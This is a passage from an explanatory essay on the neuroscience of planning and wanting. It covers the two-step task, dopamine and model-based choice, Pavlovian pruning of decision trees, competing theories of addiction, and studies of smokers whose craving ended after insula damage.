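This makes K.C.'s choices weaker evidence about planning, because he may have had a good sense of what money is worth without working out anything about his own future. The comparison is imperfect, since the patients' task used photographs and delays of seconds, while K.C.'s used money and delays of years. Scans also showed damage confined to the hippocampus in only one of the patients. The animal evidence is mixed. *A framework for uniting space and time in the mind and brain* (2025) cites several studies in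 which damage to the hippocampus made rats less patient, but Patt and colleagues also cite one in which the animals kept waiting, as the patients did.

### Whether people look ahead at all

A person can make the same choice from general knowledge or by working out what will follow. Psychologists use the two-step task to distinguish the two. In a version with rooms instead of abstract patterns, the player first chooses door A or door B. Door A leads to the green room 70% of the time and the blue room 30%, and door B does the reverse. Each room has two boxes, and each box gives a reward with a probability that changes slowly during the game.

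Suppose the best box in each room seems to pay half the time. The player takes door A, happens to end up in the blue room, opens the best box there and wins. She raises her estimate for that box from 0.5 to 0.6. What she does next depends on how she chooses:

- If she looks ahead, door A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and door B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. She switches to B, which usually leads to the blue room.
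- If she relies on stored values, door A has just led to a win, so its value rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while B stays at 0.5. She takes A again.

| What happened after door A | Model-free player leans towards | Model-based player leans towards |
|---|---|---|
| Usual room, win | A | A |
| Unusual room, win | A | B |
| Usual room, no win | B | B |
| Unusual room, no win | B | A |

The trials with an unusual room tell the two players apart. Most people do some of each.

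*Dopamine Enhances Model-Based over Model-Free Choice Behavior* reports that 18 people made more model-based choices on levodopa than on a placebo, meaning that they took more account of how the doors worked, even though people tend to associate dopamine with impulsiveness. Each person played once on levodopa and once on the placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* adds that people with Parkinson's disease who were off their medication looked ahead less than healthy people, and that the medication corrected this.

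The drug changed how much people planned, which is different from changing what they wanted, and the result can be explained without assuming that a feeling caused the change. The same review suggests that dopamine may make people more willing to put in mental effort, and looking ahead takes more effort than repeating what worked. If so, levodopa affected these volunteers' thinking much as it affected KD's eye movements. It could also have improved the part of the brain used for looking ahead, and *Goals and Habits in the Brain* favours an effect on frontal regions over one on habits.

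The study had 18 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. More dopamine may not always mean more planning. *Effects of dopamine D2/3 and opioid receptor antagonism* predicted that blocking one family of dopamine receptors would also push people towards planning, by changing how they weigh its drawbacks against its benefits.

### Plans that start with a loss

People who look ahead have to decide where to stop, because the number of possible paths grows so quickly. Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, found that people tend to stop at a large loss without considering what comes after it. This is called pruning, because it cuts off branches of the decision tree.

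A small invented tree shows how it works. The player makes three moves, each with two options, and wants the highest total:

| Path | First move | Second move | Third move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −70 | +140 | +20 | 90 |
| 2 | −70 | +140 | −20 | 50 |
| 3 | −70 | −20 | +20 | −70 |
| 4 | −70 | −20 | −20 | −110 |
| 5 | +20 | +20 | +20 | 60 |
| 6 | +20 | +20 | −20 | 20 |
| 7 | +20 | −20 | +20 | 20 |
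| 8 | +20 | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The whole tree has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 moves. A player who stops thinking at −70 considers only eight of them and never follows paths 1 to 4 to the end. She picks path 5 and scores 60, when she could have scored 90 on path 1. If the first loss were 140 instead of 70, path 1 would total 20, and pruning would save the same effort without lowering her score.

A sensible planner would therefore prune when large losses are seldom worth accepting and stop pruning when they often are. But Huys and colleagues report that people kept pruning even when it was "overwhelmingly counterproductive". That makes pruning look more like a reflex than a chosen strategy, and they call it Pavlovian. *Models of morality* describes a Pavlovian system as one that produces automatic approach to good things and withdrawal from bad ones, and in the pruning task people withdrew from a thought.

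Pruning is different from hating losses. Someone who counts every loss double would also reject path 1, because −140 + 140 + 20 is only 20. But if the second move gained 240 instead of 140, she would score path 1 at 120 and take it. A player who prunes would still choose path 5, because she stops planning before she reaches the 240. Her preferences are ordinary, unlike the first player's. Huys and colleagues found pruning in addition to any dislike of losses.

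Damasio thought that somatic markers save effort in a similar way. The pruning experiments support the idea that people take such shortcuts, and they show that the shortcuts can make people miss better options. The researchers inferred pruning from people's choices, so the experiments don't show that a feeling causes it. A chess program can also prune by dropping any line that loses a queen, and it will miss some good sacrifices as a result.

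A link with mood would make an emotional explanation more likely. In the 2012 experiment, people with more low-level symptoms of depression pruned more. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* then tested people who had depression. They still looked ahead, and they pruned at large losses as much as the healthy group did, whatever depression had done to their feelings. The researchers had wondered whether low serotonin in depression would disturb pruning, but they didn't measure brain chemistry, so they couldn't tell whether these patients' serotonin was unusual.

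## Addiction as evidence about wanting and planning

Unlike apathy, in which rewards lose much of their pull on people, addiction gives one reward too much pull. A woman may want to give up smoking, expect little pleasure from her next cigarette and still walk to the shop in the rain for a packet. Cases like hers can seem to show that craving drives people to pursue goals, and that nobody would pursue anything without it.

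Even if addiction shows ordinary motivation with craving amplified, it doesn't follow that people need craving to pursue goals. Stronger craving may make people pursue something more, even if they could also pursue it without craving. To learn whether craving is necessary, researchers need to study people who have lost it, such as smokers whose craving for cigarettes disappeared overnight because of brain damage.

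### How "wanting" could grow without more pleasure

The traditional explanation of addiction was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and carry on to avoid withdrawal. But nicotine isn't strongly pleasurable, withdrawal from cocaine is often mild, and many people relapse months after withdrawal has ended. Robinson and Berridge proposed their incentive-sensitisation theory in 1993 partly to explain these facts. It goes like this:

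1. A vulnerable person takes a drug repeatedly, with breaks in between. Her dopamine system comes to react more strongly to the drug, which is the opposite of tolerance. This change is called sensitisation.
2. The change lasts for months or years after she stops.
3. Dopamine produces "wanting" rather than "liking", so her "wanting" grows while her "liking" stays level or falls.
4. She learns to associate the drug with cues, such as a lighter, a particular bar or a mental picture of smoking. These cues now set off bursts of unusually strong "wanting".
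5. Long after withdrawal has ended, a cue can lead her to relapse, even if she doesn't expect to enjoy the drug much.

Craving also depends on the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette until near the end of a long flight, when they will soon be able to have one.

Robinson and Berridge say their theory requires only that the gap between "wanting" and "liking" grows as addiction develops. A diagram in the 1993 paper showed "liking" falling, and a critic later objected that drug users often report no loss of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge accept some of the blame for the confusion. In a ten-year study of drinkers, those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

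In experiments on rats, researchers used light to stimulate part of the amygdala when the animals encountered a rod that gave mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid the rod after one or two shocks, but these rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it. When the researchers paired the same stimulation with sugar, rats pursued sugar and ignored cocaine, and pairing it with cocaine had the reverse effect. These results show that a brain can "want" something painful, but because the stimulation was artificial, they don't show that addicted people usually do.

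"Wanting" also differs from expected utility. Rats approach a cue more eagerly when it predicts a reward half the time than when it predicts one every time, even though the uncertain cue has half the expected utility. This may help explain the appeal of gambling.

People can apparently "want" something without consciously craving it. Fischman let cocaine users press one button for a very low dose of cocaine and another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had sampled them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. This is good evidence that an unfelt process can influence drug taking. It doesn't show that people can carry out a plan without craving, because pressing a button without knowing what it delivers isn't goal-directed action.

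Brain scans are harder to interpret because some show addicted people's dopamine systems reacting more strongly than usual, while others show them reacting less. Robinson and Berridge argue that a laboratory with no connection to drugs suppresses the sensitised response. Consistent with this, cocaine users showed strong dopamine responses when they prepared the drug with their usual equipment. The explanation is reasonable, but researchers need to say in advance which settings should produce a strong response. If they could attribute every weak response to the setting, the theory would be hard to refute.

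Researchers also dispute whether the theory covers every drug. Robinson and Berridge (2026) argue in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that it covers opioids, but acknowledge that other researchers think people can use opioids without the dopamine systems the theory relies on.

### Compulsions from Parkinson's drugs

Ropinirole, the drug that helped KD out of his apathy, is a dopamine agonist. Some people who take dopamine agonists for Parkinson's disease develop strong urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex. Robinson and Berridge report that unmedicated Parkinson's patients are less likely than other people to have addictions, so the disease alone probably doesn't explain these urges.

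Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because studies count different things:

- Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found signs of impulse control disorder in 15.4% of 253 patients taking agonists and 6.9% of 217 patients who weren't.
- *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports such disorders in 12.7% of 613 Spanish patients and 1.6% of 179 people without Parkinson's. The risk rose with the dose of agonist.
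- *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium* cites a French study in which 46% of patients on agonists developed one over five years.
- In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, 15.1% of patients reported compulsive shopping and 4.2% pathological gambling.

Doctors didn't assign these drugs at random, so patients on agonists may have differed from the others in ways that also affect impulse control. The link with dose makes it more likely that the drugs contribute. But many patients on agonists never develop a compulsion, so stimulating dopamine receptors isn't enough to cause one. In the Spanish study, affected patients were more likely to have had similar problems or an impulsive personality before the disease, which fits the idea that only some people are vulnerable.

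Some patients also start to crave their levodopa and take far more than their doctors prescribe. Robinson and Berridge say that these patients don't necessarily like the medicine more than other patients do. In a scanning study, patients whose brains released more dopamine after taking levodopa reported wanting it more compulsively, but not liking it more. This is some of the best human evidence for the theory, because these people developed new urges while taking a drug that acts on the dopamine system.

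### When the drug loses its worth

Several other theories of addiction put less weight on "wanting". According to habit theory, drug cues come to trigger drug taking directly after enough repetition, without any thought of what the drug is worth. For example, the psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking as he spoke. Some habit theorists add a later stage, compulsion, in which even bad experiences with the drug no longer weaken the habit.

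The psychologist Gene Heyman argues that people with addictions take drugs voluntarily, in response to the rewards and drawbacks. Hogarth (2020), in *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, also thinks that people choose drugs for what they expect to get from them, and that distress greatly raises a drug's expected value for people who use it to cope.

These theories make different predictions about a smoker who has just smoked until she wants no more. She repeatedly chooses whether to earn cigarettes or chocolate, but doesn't receive either until the end.

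| Theory | Before she smokes again | After she smokes again and enjoys it less |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | She chooses cigarettes as often as before | She gradually chooses them less |
| Compulsion | She chooses cigarettes as often as before | She still chooses them as often |
| Choice that responds to incentives | She chooses them less at once | She keeps choosing them less |
| Distress relief | She chooses them less at once, unless she is upset | She keeps choosing them less, unless she is upset |
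| Incentive sensitisation | A cue can still make her "want" one | A cue can still make her "want" one |

Hogarth reviewed 11 human tests of this general kind, and eight did not support habit theory. In the other three, the drug users who seemed to act from habit also understood the task less well, so they may just have been paying less attention. Rats form drug-seeking habits when they have a single lever, but their choices usually remain goal-directed when two levers offer different rewards, a situation closer to ordinary life.

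The 11 human tests are weaker evidence about addiction than they may seem, because only three lowered the value of the drug itself. The others lowered the value of things such as snacks or avoiding a shock. The three drug tests used young adult smokers, who chose between points for tobacco and points for chocolate, and someone who has used heroin for ten years might behave differently. *Does compulsion explain addiction?* also questions the sharp division between habit and goal-directed choice, because the brain areas involved overlap. Ersche (2024) objected in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* that the article describes how addiction differs from obsessive-compulsive disorder but leaves out much of what they share.

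Hogarth's evidence for distress relief includes an experiment in which smokers smoked until they wanted no more. Those whom the experimenters put in a good mood then chose tobacco less often. Those who felt worse after a procedure meant to lower their mood chose it more often than before, even though they had just smoked. But more dependent drinkers aren't reliably more sensitive to bad moods. This sensitivity is more closely linked to psychiatric symptoms and to drinking to cope, so distress relief may explain some people's addictions better than others'. Robinson and Berridge point to cocaine users who showed no lasting mood disturbance during 28 days of abstinence.

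Incentive sensitisation could also explain the smokers' behaviour, since stress can strengthen "wanting". The placebo that stopped sad people from being more helpful might distinguish between the two explanations. If upset smokers believed that a pill had made their mood unchangeable for the next hour, they couldn't expect tobacco to bring relief. Hogarth's theory predicts that they would lose their extra interest in tobacco, while incentive sensitisation predicts that much of it would remain.

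The evidence on quitting partly supports Heyman. Only 25–40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many people who abuse drugs in their twenties stop by themselves in their thirties or forties. People also choose drugs less often in the experiments Hogarth reviews when the alternative reward is larger or the drug takes more effort to get. Robinson and Berridge accept that addicted people respond to incentives, but suggest that many of those who quit unaided were never strongly sensitised. That might be right, but unless researchers can measure sensitisation independently of whether people quit, this explanation comes close to defining addiction as whatever people can't give up.

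The two views also conflict less than they seem. Robinson and Berridge say an urge can be compulsive even if a person resists it many times. Suppose someone trying to quit smoking feels five urges a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each, independently of the others. Her chance of going 30 days without smoking is 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%. So she will probably smoke within the month, even though she chooses not to nearly every time she feels an urge.

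### Planning for the drug and against it

Getting drugs often takes a lot of planning. A heroin user may have to raise money, find a seller and negotiate a price, with new obstacles each day. Some Parkinson's patients who crave levodopa visit several neurologists to collect extra prescriptions. A fixed habit couldn't produce this behavior. These people's world models evidently still work well enough for planning, so addiction has more likely changed how they rank outcomes.

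Suppose a woman values an evening without smoking at 6 and a cigarette at 4, so at home she doesn't smoke. In a bar, the smell of smoke raises the value of a cigarette to 9, and she starts working out who might give her one. Her predictions about what smoking will do to her haven't changed. The next morning, a cigarette is worth 4 to her again, and she regrets smoking.

Someone trying to stop drinking can plan in the morning for what she will want in the evening, by arranging to meet her friends somewhere other than the bar. People who give up drugs pursue that goal against one of the strongest urges they ever feel, and they probably don't crave abstinence in the same way. This suggests that people can pursue goals they don't crave. It doesn't show that they can do so without emotion, since fear, shame or hope may keep them going.

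### Smokers who lost the urge

Naqvi, Rudrauf and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the Insula Disrupts Addiction to Cigarette Smoking*, studied 69 people who had been smoking more than five cigarettes a day when they suffered brain damage. In 19 of them, the damage included the insula, a region of the cortex involved in sensing the state of the body. The researchers counted someone's addiction as disrupted if they quit within a day, found it easy, never started again and felt no urge to smoke afterwards.

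| | Insula damaged | Other damage |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 19 | 50 |
| Quit smoking | 13 (68%) | 19 (38%) |
| Addiction disrupted | 12 (63%) | 4 (8%) |

After Naqvi and colleagues allowed for the extent of the damage, the difference in how many quit wasn't statistically significant, but the difference in how easily they quit was much clearer. One man, N., had smoked more than 40 cigarettes a day and had never tried to stop. After a stroke damaged his left insula, he said his "body forgot the urge to smoke".

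Many patients were recalling events from years earlier, and their injuries usually extended beyond the insula. A later study, described in *The insula in nicotine use disorder*, partly addresses these problems. It followed 156 smokers after strokes and found that insula damage raised the odds of staying off cigarettes for three months. These patients also had milder withdrawal symptoms, so relief from distress may partly explain why they found quitting easy. *The Insula* notes that some smokers with insula damage relapse, though they tend to stay off cigarettes for longer first.

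*Brain lesions disrupting addiction map to a common human brain circuit* (Joutsa, Moussawi and colleagues, 2022) combined 67 patients from the Iowa group that Naqvi and colleagues had studied with 62 from Rochester, New York. Of these 129 smokers, 34 met the same strict criteria. Their injuries were in many parts of the brain, and no single location was significantly linked to losing the addiction.

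The researchers then used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which parts of the brain tend to be active at the same time as each damaged spot, and which tend to do the opposite. The injuries that ended addiction were in places whose activity normally rises and falls with that of the insula and parts of the cingulate and outer frontal cortex, and moves in the opposite direction to that of the inner frontal cortex. This pattern was similar in both groups of patients. It also resembled one linked to lower alcoholism risk scores in 186 veterans with head injuries, though those scores came from a personality questionnaire and didn't measure drinking.

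### Whether they kept their other goals

These patients stopped both craving cigarettes and smoking, which if anything suggests that heavy smoking depends on craving. They don't show that people can keep pursuing a goal after they stop craving it. But the definition of disruption required both changes, so finding them together in these patients isn't a discovery. Naqvi and colleagues asked only those who had quit whether they still had urges, so they would have missed anyone who lost the urge and kept smoking. They suggest that this may happen after damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, which could remove conscious urges but leave the automatic tendency to smoke. Asking patients who still smoke about their urges would be an easy way to check.

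There is only thin evidence for a more optimistic reading, that the patients lost a craving and otherwise carried on as before, so people can manage without craving. In a follow-up survey, none of the insula patients with disrupted addiction reported eating less, wanting food less or enjoying it less. Joutsa and colleagues had test results for 57 of their patients, and found no significant differences in intelligence, planning skills, memory or mood between those who lost the addiction and those who went on smoking. But Elliot and KD also had normal intelligence, and neither could run his life. Joutsa and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't assess how well patients managed from day to day.

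This gap matters because some brain damage may end an addiction by weakening motivation in general. *Disruption of Cigarette Smoking Addiction After Dorsal Striatum Damage* lists a patient who had used alcohol, cocaine, opiates and other drugs for more than ten years. After an overdose damaged his globus pallidus, which KD's strokes had also damaged, drugs no longer gave him pleasure and he stayed off them for at least six months. To rule out a general loss of motivation in the smokers, researchers would need to measure how hard the smokers work for ordinary rewards, as researchers did with apathetic patients, and ask their families which activities they still start without prompting.

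Even good results on those measures would show only that people can pursue other goals without craving cigarettes, as non-smokers already do. The patients who kept their appetite for food still had at least one ordinary urge. N. also still had some feeling about cigarettes. In hospital, his roommate often went out to smoke and came back smelling of it, which disgusted N. so much that he asked to change rooms.
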